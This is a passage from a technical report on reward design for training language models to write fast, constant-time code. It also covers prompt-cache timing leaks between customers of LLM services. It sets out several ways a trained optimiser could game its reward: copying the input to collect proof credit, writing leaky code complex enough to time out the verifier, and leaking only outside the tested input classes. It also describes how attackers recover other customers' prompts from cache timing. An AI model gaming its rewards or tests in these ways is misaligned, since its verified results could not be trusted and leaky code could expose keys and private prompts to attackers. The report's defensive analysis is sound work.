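The two slower methods left 4.4% and 3.8% of the programs without a verdict, and Binsec/Rel decided all of them. On an implementation of Curve25519, an elliptic-curve function used to agree on keys, the slower methods timed out after about 11,000 and 13,000 instructions. Binsec/Rel covered 10 million in 1,166 seconds and proved the code constant-time. Whether a candidate times out therefore depends on the verifier as well as the code.

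### What bounded exploration leaves unproved

Binsec/Rel explores a program up to a depth that the tester chooses. If it stops after *k* steps without finding a leak, the program is constant-time up to *k*, meaning that two runs with the same public input cannot differ in their first *k* steps. The program could still leak at the next step, so the result is a full proof only if Binsec/Rel has explored every path from a sufficiently general starting state. This is often possible for cryptographic code because the input length limits the number of loop iterations, and the tester can fix that length.

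The proof then covers only the chosen length. If the verifier checks a routine on 64-byte messages but the benchmark times it on 16-kilobyte ones, a candidate could use constant-time code for 64 bytes and a leaky shortcut for anything longer. It would have a valid proof and still receive the full speed reward. To prevent this, the benchmark should use only lengths the verifier has covered.

An analysis can also end without a verdict for reasons other than a timeout. The 2019 version of Binsec/Rel does not support floating-point instructions or dynamically linked libraries, so a single floating-point instruction could prevent a candidate from being analysed. A reward function should therefore treat unsupported code and crashes like timeouts.

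ct-verif, an older verifier, works on LLVM intermediate representation (IR), the form that a program takes inside the LLVM compiler between source and machine code. It combines two copies of the program into one and tries to prove that the branches and addresses of both copies always agree. This method can give a proof without a fixed limit on loop iterations. According to Fourné and colleagues, ct-verif reports an inconclusive result when it cannot decide. They also found that it may print warnings after a successful run, so a reward function that searches the log for warnings could reject code that ct-verif had proved safe.

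### Compilers and processors

A proof about source code or LLVM IR does not cover changes that the compiler makes later. Daniel and colleagues found leaks in the binaries of two sorting functions that ct-verif had approved. The compiler gcc introduced the leaks with optimisation switched off, and the LLVM-based compiler clang introduced them in its last stages when compiling for an older processor type. In the journal version of the paper, Daniel, Bardin and Rezk (2022) extended the compiler study from 408 binaries to 4,148 and found that gcc's optimisations tend to preserve constant-time code, while clang's tend to break it. Avoiding optimisation does not reliably prevent leaks, since Schneider and colleagues found compiler-made leaks at every optimisation level they tested.

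An example in *Constant-Time Code* (Pornin, 2025) shows why this matters for a speed reward. A function derived from the BearSSL library replaces one array with another only if a secret condition holds. The source code computes a mask of all ones or all zeros and applies it to every word, so that the memory accesses are the same in both cases. Clang 18.1.3 recognised that the mask represented a yes-or-no condition and produced a branch that skips the copying when the condition is false. Tricks of this kind still worked around 2015, when BearSSL was written.

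If a tester verifies the source but times the binary, this reward function combines a proof about one program with a speed score for another. Any leaky shortcut that the compiler adds after the check then raises the reward. The optimiser would learn to write leak-free source code that triggers such shortcuts. The tester should therefore verify the same binary that the benchmark times and users run.

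Gerlach, Pietsch and Schwarz, in *Do Compilers Break Constant-time Guarantees?*, found that compilers can both introduce and remove timing leaks. In 33% of their samples, C code that looked constant-time compiled to a leaky binary. Of the samples that looked leaky, 56% produced a constant-time binary. A source-level check can therefore also reject candidates that would have been safe after compilation.

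A proof about the binary still depends on a model of the processor. Binsec/Rel's standard model covers branches and memory addresses but not how long individual instructions take, so the tool would not report the secret-dependent division behind KyberSlash. Gerlach and colleagues found that shift instructions in OpenSSL's code for the RC5 cipher took different times for different operands on an Intel processor. Standard checkers miss this kind of leak, so the team rewrote the binary to make it detectable, adding operand-dependent branches and memory accesses before each such instruction.

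Conoly and colleagues model division by treating its operands as leaked, and their proof extends through compilation to RISC-V assembly. This proof depends on the Coq proof assistant and on a description of what each RISC-V instruction leaks. If that description is incomplete, the code can still leak on a real processor. Processors also execute some instructions speculatively, before it is certain that the program needs them, and attacks such as Spectre exploit the traces this leaves. Pornin expects the problem to grow because processors increasingly translate machine code internally in ways their makers do not publish.

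Once the optimiser finds a gap in the verifier's model, code that leaks through that gap passes every time. A timing test on the target machine can catch some of these leaks, and *FreeSBee* uses one alongside static analysis.

### How LLM-VeriOpt pays for a proof

*LLM-VeriOpt*, by Fang, Kang and colleagues, shows how a model responds when proofs affect its reward. They trained Qwen-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to optimise functions written in LLVM IR. Their verifier, Alive2, uses an SMT solver to check whether an optimised function behaves like the original. Unlike a constant-time checker, it does not look for timing leaks, so it would accept a branch in place of BearSSL's mask if the results stayed the same.

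The team used LLVM's instcombine pass as a model answer. This is a hand-written part of the compiler that replaces short instruction sequences with cheaper ones. Training used GRPO in several stages. In the stage aimed at correctness, the reward for an answer is

*r* = *t*(1 + *a*(1 + *m*)) + *b*

where *t* is 1 if the answer has the required format, *a* is 1 if Alive2 proves equivalence, and *m* is 1 if the answer is identical to instcombine's. Each is otherwise 0. The last term, *b*, is a BLEU score between 0 and 1, which measures how much of the answer's text overlaps with instcombine's.

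| Answer | Proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong format | Not counted | *b* |
| Right format, not verified | No | 1 + *b* |
| Copy of the input | Yes | 2 + *b* |
| New code, verified | Yes | 2 + *b* |
| Identical to instcombine's answer | Yes | 4 |

The format and similarity terms require no proof, so an unverified answer can earn almost 2 points. A verified answer in the right format always earns more. The similarity term gives a failed answer some credit for being close to a good one. Fang and colleagues included it because the untrained model produced too few successes for GRPO to learn from.

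Fang and colleagues list inconclusive results as a separate outcome in their evaluation but do not explicitly say how training scored them. The formula implies that *a* is 0, since Alive2 has not proved equivalence. An inconclusive answer would therefore get 1 + *b*, the same as an answer that Alive2 had shown to be wrong and less than the model would get for copying the input.

A second reward in this stage applies to the model's reasoning, where it writes a draft and predicts Alive2's response. A correct prediction that the draft will pass earns 1 point. A correct prediction that it will fail earns

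0.5 + 0.5 × BLEU(predicted message, Alive2's message).

A faulty draft can thus earn between half a point and a full point without any proof. In principle, the model could deliberately write an obvious mistake, predict the error message and correct the mistake in its final answer. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that this could earn as much as a correct first draft, but they found that training came to favour correct drafts because the exact error messages were hard to predict. This formula has no separate case for an inconclusive draft either.

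The last stage rewards speed. If *u* is the estimated running time of the original divided by that of the answer, the reward is

*r* = 0 if Alive2 does not prove equivalence or *u* ≤ 1;
*r* = min(1, (*u* − 1)/(*U* − 1))^γ otherwise.

*U* is the speed-up at which the reward reaches its maximum. LLM-VeriOpt sets it at the 80th percentile of instcombine's speed-ups on the training functions. The exponent γ is greater than 1, which favours large gains over small ones. With γ at 2 and *U* at 3, for example, a speed-up of 1.5 earns 0.06 and a speed-up of 2 earns 0.25. Any speed-up of 3 or more earns 1, so a leaky shortcut that made a candidate ten times faster would earn no more than a speed-up of 3.

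This formula gives zero reward to any answer without a proof, whether wrong or inconclusive, and to copies of the input. It therefore meets the condition from the tacet section that a missing verdict should receive no more reward than the reference.

The running times in the formula are estimates, calculated by adding up a value that LLVM assigns to each instruction. This avoids measurement noise, but it counts every instruction once, whether a run executes it many times or never. Adding an early exit to a loop would raise the estimate because it adds a branch, while replacing several mask operations with one branch could lower it. Training with this estimate and a check of behaviour alone would therefore discourage some timing leaks and encourage others.

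### Copying the input

Fang and colleagues tested the models on 4,386 functions kept out of the training data. The base model received one worked example in its prompt.

| Result | Base model | After correctness training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 3,210 (73.2%) | 3,926 (89.5%) | 3,940 (89.9%) |
| Verified copy of the input | 2,490 (56.8%) | 59 (1.4%) | 67 (1.5%) |
| Verified and changed | 720 (16.4%) | 3,867 (88.2%) | 3,873 (88.3%) |
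| Different behaviour | 185 (4.2%) | 227 (5.2%) | 237 (5.4%) |
| Invalid code | 927 (21.1%) | 161 (3.7%) | 132 (3.0%) |
| Inconclusive | 64 (1.5%) | 72 (1.6%) | 66 (1.5%) |

(The four main outcomes for the final model add up to 4,375, which is 11 short of the total.)

A model can have a high rate of verified answers and still optimise almost nothing. The base model's verified rate was 73.2%, but more than three-quarters of its verified answers were copies of the input, and only 1.2% of all its answers made the code faster. An early trained version, which the team used mainly to collect typical mistakes, had a lower verified rate of 50.1% but produced faster code on average because it tried to change the functions.

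Copying is a simple way to exploit any reward given for the proof itself. Under the correctness formula, a copy with a BLEU score of 0.4 would earn 2.4 points. A serious attempt with a score of 0.8 would earn 2.8 if Alive2 verifies it and 1.8 if not, so it is worth more on average only if it succeeds more than 60% of the time. If success means matching instcombine exactly, which earns 4 points, a 27% success rate is enough. The bonus for matching therefore provides much of the deterrent against copying, but it is available only when the designer already has a good answer for the model to imitate.

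A reward for faster constant-time code usually has no such answer. If the reference is constant-time, the optimiser can get a proof without risk by returning an unchanged copy, so a reward of one point per proof would teach it to do that. The speed formula avoids this by using the proof only as a gate.

The final model's code was 2.30 times as fast as the unoptimised original by geometric mean, compared with 2.39 times for instcombine. These figures use the original code wherever Alive2 did not verify the answer. The model's code was faster than instcombine's on 20.1% of functions and slower on 22.6%. Choosing the better of the two for each function gave a 17% improvement over instcombine alone.

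Inconclusive answers did not become more common during training, although the model attempted far more changes. Among valid answers that differed from the input, the inconclusive share fell from 6.6% in the base model to 1.6% in the final model. This is some evidence that a model can learn to write code that its verifier can check conclusively when inconclusive answers earn no extra reward.

However, the result comes from favourable conditions. Fang and colleagues removed every function for which Alive2 had timed out on instcombine's own version, and built the test set the same way. They also excluded functions longer than 2,048 tokens. The model therefore worked only on short functions for which Alive2 could verify at least one good optimisation. Even among these, they found a couple of cases where Alive2 returned the wrong result, probably because it checks only a limited number of loop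 iterations.

### How code becomes hard to verify

An optimiser can cause a timeout without slowing the program much. A verifier such as Binsec/Rel has to explore both sides of every branch that could go either way depending on public data. Ten independent branches in sequence give 1,024 paths, which take about a second to check at one path per millisecond. Thirty give about a billion paths, which take about 12 days. The running program follows a single path, so thirty predictable branches might add only a few dozen cycles. Gerlach and colleagues note that this growth in paths, called path explosion, makes symbolic analysis better at finding leaks than at proving their absence.

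Whether Binsec/Rel finds a leak within the time limit also depends on where the leak is in the code. It would find an early exit at the first branch almost at once. If the leak comes after thirty public branches, the verifier may reach it quickly down one path, or may first use up its time on paths where the leak does not occur. A candidate could also slow the analysis by computing memory addresses in a complicated way. When Binsec/Rel's memory tracking cannot determine whether two addresses are the same, the solver has to resolve the question instead. That tracking accounts for most of the tool's advantage in the earlier comparison, where it made the analysis 569 times faster.

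This can happen even if the optimiser has no information about how the verifier works. Unrolling loops and adding special cases for common inputs are ordinary ways to speed up code, and both can make it harder to analyse. If timeouts earn a high reward, training will reinforce whichever of these techniques cause them.

### Scoring a timeout

The next table uses invented speed gains. The reference earns zero, a proof pays the full gain and a counterexample costs 10 points.

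| Candidate | Verifier's result | Timeout paid as a pass | Timeout paid as the reference | Timeout paid as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and simple, 10% faster | Proof | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Safe but complex, 15% faster | Timeout | 15 | 0 | −10 |
| Leaky and simple, 20% faster | Counterexample | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Leaky and complex, 18% faster | Timeout | 18 | 0 | −10 |

If a timeout earns the same reward as a pass, the candidate with the complex leak scores highest. The same happens when tacet's inconclusive results are rewarded as passes. The other two rules remove that candidate's advantage over the reference, but each has a drawback.

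If a timeout earns zero and a counterexample loses 10 points, an optimiser that keeps producing leaks can raise its score by making them harder to analyse. Scoring a timeout as a failure removes this incentive but also discourages optimisations that are hard to verify.

LLM-VeriOpt's speed reward avoids both problems by giving failures, timeouts and unchanged code the same zero. A leaky candidate then gains nothing by being complex enough to time out, and a difficult optimisation that times out scores no worse than a copy of the original code. However, many groups of candidates may contain only zeros, which gives GRPO no training signal. Fang and colleagues had first trained the model to produce verifiable code, so by the last stage most of its answers could earn a reward.

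Leaving failures unpenalised also encourages risky attempts. With the earlier values for γ and *U*, a threefold speed-up that is proved 30% of the time earns 0.30 on average, while a twofold speed-up that is always proved earns 0.25. This is acceptable if the system discards every unverified program, as LLM-VeriOpt does by falling back to the original code.

That fallback determines which program to use, but the reward needs a separate rule. If the reward function scores the speed of the rejected candidate, a system can return the reference to its users after each timeout and still train the model to produce timeouts. The reward is consistent with the fallback if it uses the speed of whichever program the system would return.

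### Time limits that depend on the machine

A time limit in seconds reintroduces some of the noise that formal verification was supposed to remove. If a proof takes 110 seconds on an idle machine and the limit is 120, a 10% slowdown makes it time out. The same candidate could then earn 15 points in one batch and zero in the next. When several verifiers share a machine, checking one very hard candidate could also use so much memory that the other checks time out. Under GRPO, the other candidates' lower scores would raise the hard candidate's relative score.

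A deterministic limit counts units of work, such as solver steps or explored instructions, instead of seconds. Some solvers, including Z3, which Alive2 uses, can stop after a set amount of internal work. With the same program, software version and random seed, the result should then be the same on a fast or slow machine. A limit in seconds is still useful for stopping a stuck process, but a run that reaches it should be repeated rather than scored.

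The advantage of deterministic limits is that the reward depends on the candidate and not on the machine's load. They do not stop an optimiser from making code complex, and may even make the boundary easier to learn, because a given program always falls on the same side of it.

### A limit based on the reference

A single time limit treats functions very unequally. The table shows how long Binsec/Rel took on a laptop to prove that five programs are constant-time, and the limit each would get if it were set at five times the proof time.

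| Program | Machine instructions | Proof time | Five times the proof time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES, BearSSL | 357 | 0.6 s | 3 s |
| SHA-512, libsodium | 16,312 | 7.1 s | 36 s |
| Padding removal, OpenSSL | 424 | 406 s | 34 min |
| Curve25519, optimised | 4,643 | 401 s | 33 min |
| Curve25519, not optimised | 7,083 | 1,166 s | 97 min |

A program's length hardly predicts how long its proof takes. The padding routine has about one-fortieth as many instructions as SHA-512, but its proof took 57 times as long. With a two-minute limit, the last three programs in the table would time out even if the optimiser returned them unchanged. The same limit is 17 times as long as SHA-512 needs, so an optimised version could be much more complex to verify and still finish in time.

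Setting the limit relative to the reference ensures that an unchanged copy can be proved in time, so the optimiser always has a safe option with a known reward. It also allows candidates in different tasks a similar increase in complexity. Very short proofs need a minimum limit, because ordinary variation between equally good programs could cause timeouts under a three-second limit. The limit works best when measured in units of solver work, for the reasons given above.

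The tester should set the limit once, from the original program. If each accepted candidate set a new limit, the limit could grow fivefold at every step, reaching 625 times its original value after four steps.

This method does not work when the verifier cannot prove the reference itself. The tester can then verify smaller parts of the program separately or use a better verifier. Fang and colleagues instead removed such functions from training, which keeps the rewards usable but gives the model no practice on the code that is hardest to check.

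### Safe code that times out

All of these rules withhold the reward from safe code that is too complex to verify in time, and the evidence suggests that this happens often. In the comparison by Daniel and colleagues, all 13 programs that the second method left undecided were constant-time. Gerlach and colleagues, who allowed two minutes per test, reported timeouts for SHA hash function implementations that manual inspection found to be safe. In one of the five libraries they tested, the verifier also timed out on ChaCha20 and Poly1305, which they describe as constant-time in every library. Treating a timeout as evidence of a leak would usually be wrong for code like this.

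But people wrote those programs with no reward for timeouts. In a training run, the optimiser can learn to produce leaky programs that time out, so the share of leaky programs among the timeouts could be much higher. The consequences of a mistake also differ. Withholding the reward from a safe candidate loses a speed improvement, while rewarding a leaky one can put a program that exposes keys into use and make the optimiser more likely to produce similar programs.

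The loss should be moderate for most cryptographic routines, which have short code and loops of known length. Binsec/Rel proved all 296 constant-time programs in its test, and only four took longer than two minutes. The loss could be much larger for more ambitious changes. According to Fang and colleagues, LLM-Vectorizer, an earlier system that rewrote code to process several values at once, obtained proofs from Alive2 for 38% of its attempts. Some of the others were wrong, but a strict gate would also have rejected any correct ones that Alive2 could not decide.

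A designer can recover some of these programs outside the training loop by saving fast candidates that timed out and giving them a longer run, a different verifier or a human review. Meanwhile, the candidate's reward should still be no higher than the reference's. If the longer run produces a proof, the program can go into use, and the designer can add it to later training as an example of a safe, complex optimisation.

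## Prompt-cache audits: when the speed gain is itself the leak

As the dudect example showed, the result of a leak test depends on which inputs the tester compares. The same applies to services that run language models, which reply faster by reusing work from earlier prompts. This reuse is harmless if the earlier prompt came from the same customer, but it is a leak if the prompt came from someone else.

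### How a shared cache leaks

A language model reads a prompt as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes intermediate values for each one. These values depend only on the token and those before it, so two prompts with the same beginning have the same values up to the point where they differ. Prefix caching stores the values and reuses them when a later prompt starts the same way, so the reply begins sooner. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) found that caching the prompt cut the wait for the first token of the reply to about 22% of the uncached wait on an Nvidia A100 processor.

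If all customers share one cache, a fast reply to a prompt that a customer has never sent reveals that somebody else has sent it. An attacker who knows how a confidential prompt begins can try possible next words, keep the one that gets a fast reply and repeat, much as with the early-exit comparison. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, used two of their own accounts to recover an eight-word sequence from a commercial service in this way. Instead of timings, they used the number of cached tokens reported with each reply. Each position had four candidate words, giving 65,536 possible sequences, but the team needed only 32 guesses, or 258 requests including controls. Conditions were favourable, and they estimate that a 2,048-word dictionary would require about 98,000 requests.

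### The audit of 17 services

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, looked for such caches at 17 commercial providers, playing both victim and attacker. For the expected-miss class, the attacker sent a new random prompt. For the expected-hit class, the victim sent a random prompt and the attacker then sent one with the same beginning. Each measurement needed new text because the attacker's own request also fills the cache, so a repeat would be fast whether or not the victim had sent the prompt.

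The team collected 250 response times each for cache hits and cache misses and compared them with a one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The test finds the cut-off time at which the share of hits already answered exceeds the share of misses by the most. With this sample size, that gap must be about 27 percentage points to reach the team's significance level of 10⁻⁸.

When the same account was used for both roles, the test found caching at eight providers. With separate accounts, it found that seven of them, including OpenAI, shared the cache among all their users. At least five providers then made changes. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that most providers now restrict each cache to one account or organisation.

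When the victim sent each prompt only once, the audit missed four of the seven shared caches, probably because providers spread requests over many servers, each with its own cache. A single request fills only one of those caches.

A significance level of 10⁻⁸ suits auditors who want to avoid wrongly accusing a company, but it is lenient for a gate. Fahey used the same level to test the provider Groq through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Groq's replies reported that every request from the second account had used the cache, but the timing test's p-value was 0.0017, too high to count as a detection. When the two accounts contacted Groq directly, the replies reported no sharing, and the p-value was 0.0083. Relaxing the significance level to 1% would not have distinguished the two cases, because it would have flagged both.

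The count of cached tokens was better evidence than the timings here. In a training run, however, the optimiser may be rewriting the software that produces the count, so the tester would have to get the count from a source outside the candidate code.

### Whose requests are secret

The definition of constant-time code at the start of this report separates public inputs from secret ones. When an attacker uses a language model service, the public input is everything the attacker has sent, and the secret input is what other customers have sent. The service leaks if changing only the other customers' requests changes how long the attacker waits.

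A cross-customer comparison tests whether response times reveal what other customers have sent. It keeps one customer's requests the same and changes only whether somebody else has already sent the text. Comparing prompts that a single customer has and has not sent before does not test for this leak, because customers already know which prompts they have sent.

Suppose an optimiser is improving a service that has no cache. A reply starts after 1,000 milliseconds, or after 200 if the prompt's values are in a cache. In 40% of requests, the prompt repeats one from the same customer, and in another 20% it repeats one that only another customer has sent. The speed gain is the percentage reduction in the average wait. The penalty in the table is a weight λ times the percentage by which a cached reply starts sooner in the same-customer comparison. That percentage is 80 for either kind of cache.

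| Candidate | Average wait | Speed gain | Same-customer penalty, λ = 1 | Same-customer penalty, λ = 0.5 | Cross-customer gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cache | 1,000 ms | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate cache for each customer | 680 ms | 32 | −48 | −8 | 32 |
| One shared cache | 520 ms | 48 | −32 | 8 | 0 |

With a penalty weight of 1, the optimiser does best with no cache. With a weight of 0.5, it does best with the shared cache, which is the only candidate that leaks. No weight makes separate caches the best choice, because they incur the same penalty as the shared cache and save less time. The cross-customer gate gives separate caches their full reward and the shared cache nothing. A penalty based on the cross-customer comparison would also favour separate caches if its weight exceeded 0.2, the share of requests that only another customer's prompts can speed up.

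This example starts from a service without a cache, but a real project may start from one that already shares its cache, since vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, offers separate caches only as an option. vLLM's developers added that option after a published security warning, according to *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026). If the shared cache in the table were the reference code, separate caches would increase the average wait by 31%, and any reward for speed would count against them. The tester therefore has to make the reference safe before measuring speed gains against it.

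### Keeping the harmless part of the gain

Complete separation can be expensive, because many customers' prompts begin with the same public text. Coding assistants, for example, put thousands of tokens of instructions and tool descriptions before the user's request. Sun and colleagues modelled the cost by replaying 5,713 requests, each preceded by such a public prompt. Complete separation cost between 2.29 and 3.14 times as much as a shared cache. Sharing only the public text and separating customers after it raised the cost by 1.7 to 2.5%. Addagada estimates that a similar scheme keeps 93% of the benefit of caching, but tested it only in simulation.

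A gate can allow this solution if every test prompt starts with the same public text and the classes differ only in whether another customer has sent the private part that follows. The length of the public text also needs to vary. In the replay by Sun and colleagues, the cache reports reuse in blocks of 128 tokens. If the public text ends partway through a block, sharing that block also exposes the first private tokens. A test would miss this leak if its public text always filled the last block.

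In both classes, the other customer should send a request of the same length just before the measurement. If only one class has such a request, the extra work it gives the server could look like a leak or hide one.

The same-customer comparison is still useful for checking that the cache works. Sun and colleagues used four requests: Alice sends a new prompt, Bob sends the same prompt, Alice repeats it, and Bob sends an unrelated one. If only Bob's first request and Alice's repeat use the cache, the cache leaks between customers. If only Alice's repeat does, the test found no sharing on that route. If neither Bob's first request nor Alice's repeat does, the result is inconclusive, because the cache may have failed to store the prompt.

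Of 28 popular models examined on OpenRouter, 12 leaked on at least one route, one showed no sharing on the route tested, 11 gave inconclusive results and four were not tested. Without Alice's repeat, up to 12 models could have been reported as clean instead of one. As with tacet's inconclusive results, a candidate whose cache fails this repeat check should earn no more reward than the reference.

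### What the classes leave out

A provider can keep its own accounts' caches separate and still leak data between customers of an intermediary. Fahey tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no cache sharing when two accounts connected to the provider directly. Through OpenRouter, all three showed some sharing, though for OpenAI it affected only 4.8% of requests between accounts. OpenRouter used its own credentials with the providers, so they treated all its customers as a single customer. The sharing disappeared when customers supplied their own provider credentials.

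Even a single program may separate customers on one path but not on another. Sun and colleagues found a gateway that kept customers apart when it sent requests through its interface for Grok models but not when it sent them through its general OpenAI interface, so the gateway would have passed a test of the Grok interface alone.

Prompt length matters because providers often cache only long prompts. OpenAI's minimum is 1,024 tokens, according to Pennas and colleagues, so a test with 500-token prompts would miss even widespread cache sharing on such a service. They also found that the timing gap grows with the length of the shared beginning and the size of the model, and shrinks on faster processors and under heavy load.

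Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured the effect of load on a working vLLM server. The timing difference between cache hits and misses fell from 0.78 standard deviations to 0.21 when two background programs sent requests. With 250 measurements per class, the formula from the dudect section gives expected t-values of 8.7 and 2.4, so a threshold of 4.5 would usually detect the shared cache on the quieter server and miss it on the busy one. Two trials with SGLang, another serving program, did not show the same pattern but were inconclusive.

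Whether some defences pass also depends on the choice of classes. The system built by Pennas and colleagues lets customers share the cached beginning of a prompt until a second customer reuses it. It then marks the point where the two prompts diverge and stops other customers from reusing anything the owner stored beyond that point. A wrong first guess by an attacker triggers this block, so a correct second guess is as slow as a wrong one. An attacker who guesses correctly the first time still gets a fast reply.

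A test that uses new text for every measurement measures only first guesses, so it would report a leak. It would report no leak if the attacker always sent a wrong guess before the right one. Both results would be accurate for the attack tested. Pennas and colleagues estimate that attackers could recover secrets on the first attempt in 1.5% to 5% of prompts, depending on the dataset. But someone who already has a copy of a confidential prompt needs only one guess to find out whether a competitor uses it.

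*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) keeps the shared cache but, once someone has tried too many continuations of the same sensitive text, delays replies so that they take about as long as uncached ones. It does not delay the first few attempts or requests that the system classes as public. If a test made 250 attempts on one text and only the first ten were undelayed, the average timing gap would be 4% of its real size. The same test with a new text for each attempt would measure the whole gap, provided the system did not delay any of the replies.

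### Varied and hidden classes

An optimiser can also produce a cache that leaks only outside the tested classes. For example, the cache might store only text that the service has received at least three times, to save memory. If the victim in the test sends each prompt once, this shared cache never leaks during the test and earns the full speed reward. Real customers would trigger the leak routinely, because a chat program resends the whole conversation with every new message.

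The tester can make this less likely by drawing the classes at random for each test and hiding them from the optimiser. The draw should cover the length and kind of text, the number of earlier requests, the pair of accounts, the route and the load. If a candidate leaks in a fraction *f* of the possible classes and the tester draws *k* of them independently, the probability that none exposes the leak is

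(1 − *f*)ᵏ.

With 20 draws, a candidate that leaks in 10% of classes has a 12% chance of going undetected, and one that leaks in 1% has an 82% chance. Reducing that 82% to 5% takes 299 draws. If each draw needs 250 measurements per class at one second each, the tests take about 42 hours. These figures assume that the timing test always detects a leak when the draw includes it, so the real chances of missing a leak would be higher.

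Drawing classes at random also makes the reward noisier, since a candidate may pass on one draw and fail on the next. Under GRPO, the tester should use the same draw for every candidate in a group. Otherwise, a leaky candidate could score higher than another with the same leak because it got an easier test.

Hidden classes prevent an optimiser from fitting its code to a known list of test prompts, but they do not help with conditions the tester never thought to include. For example, if every draw uses the provider's own accounts, no number of draws will reveal a leak through a gateway. The optimiser can also learn the range of the draws from the rewards, because training reinforces candidates that leak only under conditions the tests rarely cover. The tester can notice this by keeping some kinds of class out of the reward and using them only to check the final program.

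Inspecting the code can cover prompts that no test tries. Sun and colleagues propose that every cache read and write should carry an identifier that the service derives from the customer's login. When they added one to a gateway connected to OpenAI, cross-customer hits fell from three in three trials to none, and customers could still reuse their own prompts. A reviewer or a verifier can check for the identifier without choosing any prompts, but has to examine every path to the cache. In one of Sun and colleagues' experiments, a second gateway further along the path replaced the identifier with its own, and the customers shared a cache again.

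## Training on measured running time: noise and wrong verdicts

Most of the incentives described so far come from calculation. But researchers have also trained models on measured running times, deliberately faulty checkers and code-quality scores, and the results show how strongly a model responds to errors in its reward. None of these experiments measured timing leaks, so any conclusion drawn from them about leak tests is an inference.

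### A calibrated sandbox

Chambon and colleagues trained models to write fast Python programs for competition problems. The supplied tests took 0.088 seconds on average, so noise of a few hundredths of a second could change which program looked faster. The team generated tests with larger inputs and kept the 1,302 problems where correct human solutions differed enough in speed to be ranked.

The machine used for timing mattered as much as the tests. When the team repeatedly timed unchanged programs on the computers that were also doing the training, a program's rank among the human solutions moved by 41 percentage points on average, so they moved the timing to a separate cluster that isolates each run. The cluster's speed still drifted, and they fitted a linear correction, which raised the rank correlation between old and fresh timings from 0.54 to 0.96. With their chosen scoring method,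 a program's score varied by about 3 percentile points between repeated measurements, while strong and weak programs were 47 points apart.

Drift affects a leak test less because the test times both classes together, but the test needs much finer resolution. A 20-cycle leak lasts about 7 nanoseconds on a 3-gigahertz processor, less than a ten-millionth of the average running time of even the original short tests. A sandbox that reliably ranks programs by speed could still be too noisy to detect the leak.

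### Combining correctness with speed

The main success measure was the share of single attempts that were correct and ranked among the fastest 50% of human solutions to the same problem. The table compares the results of several reward shapes on Qwen 2.5 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, after 10,000 training steps. Where the reward includes speed, it depends on the program's rank among the human solutions.

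| Reward | Correct | Correct and in fastest 50% | Correct and in fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Correctness only, new tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| Paid only if correct and in the fastest 30% | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |
| Part for correctness, the rest for reaching the fastest 30% | 47.6% | 29.8% | 17.8% |
| Part for correctness, the rest in proportion to rank | 47.6% | 24.3% | 12.7% |
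| Sum of separate correctness and speed scores | 35.8% | 25.4% | 15.1% |
| Speed only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With speed as the only reward, the model stopped producing correct programs. Rewarding the sum of the speed and correctness scores also did harm, because a fast but wrong program still earned the speed score. The harm was much smaller in CWM 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. With the summed reward, it scored 49.9% in the fastest-50% column, against 50.4% with the single combined condition, and its correctness fell by about two points.

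Among the rewards that require correctness first, the graded reward did worse than the simple pass-or-fail reward. Chambon and colleagues believe that coarse categories filter out some of the timing noise before it reaches the model. If they are right, that is also a reason to avoid a leak penalty that changes with every small change in a t-value.

A strict condition can also leave the model with too little to learn from. In one variant, the team cut off each test at a time limit taken from the human timings. Correctness fell by 17 to 27%, and so many groups of candidates received identical rewards that the team stopped these runs halfway.

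Each training run occupied at least eight computers for about a day, so the team first screened the rewards without training. They used each reward to score human solutions with stored timings and checked whether better solutions scored higher. How consistently a reward did this predicted later results well, with a rank correlation of 0.79 for the fastest-30% measure. A tester could screen leak rewards the same way, using programs with known leaks and copies of them with added noise.

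A second experiment also found that running time alone makes a poor reward. In *RLPF*, Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on programs in six languages, including GPU code. Their reward grades failed programs from −0.05 for an answer with no usable program to 0.10 for one that runs but gives the wrong output. A correct program gets at least 0.15, and more if it closes part of the gap between a simple baseline and an expert's version. If the baseline takes 10 seconds and the expert's version takes 2, a correct program that takes 6 seconds gets 0.5 for closing half the gap and a bonus of 0.16 for beating the baseline.

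| Reward | Correct | Correct and faster than baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.1% | 8.2% |
| Running time only | 37.9% | 31.7% |
| Correctness only | 50.0% | 31.7% |
| Full staged reward | 54.6% | 46.4% |

The model trained on running time alone produced no more fast programs than the one trained on correctness alone, and fewer correct ones. Like LLM-VeriOpt's similarity score, the ladder lets GRPO learn even when every program in a group fails. It would be risky to extend the ladder to leak tests by ranking an inconclusive result above a detected leak. Compiling brings a program closer to working, but a program is no closer to being safe because the test cannot resolve its leak.

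### Changes to GRPO

With a pass-or-fail speed reward, 40 to 50% of groups initially gave the model nothing to learn from, because the programs in each of those groups all passed or all failed. Chambon and colleagues increased the number of programs per problem to make mixed results more likely. They also used larger training batches, which average out timing errors, and this improved the fastest-30% score by up to 60%.

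A third change was to stop dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four programs are equally good, but a timing fluctuation gives them rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52. Under the usual GRPO formula, the fourth program has an advantage of 1.73, the same as if it were the only one to succeed. Subtracting only the mean gives it 0.015, so the fluctuation has little effect. The same change would protect a leak penalty from small random differences between safe candidates.

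The team also divided the training loss by a fixed length instead of each answer's length, because the usual method penalises long wrong answers too lightly. They discarded programs scored more than 30 updates earlier, because the sandbox's speed could have changed since then. A program timed in a fast period would look better than an equally good one timed after the sandbox had slowed down. This filter raised scores by about 5%.

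### Results and a shifted clock

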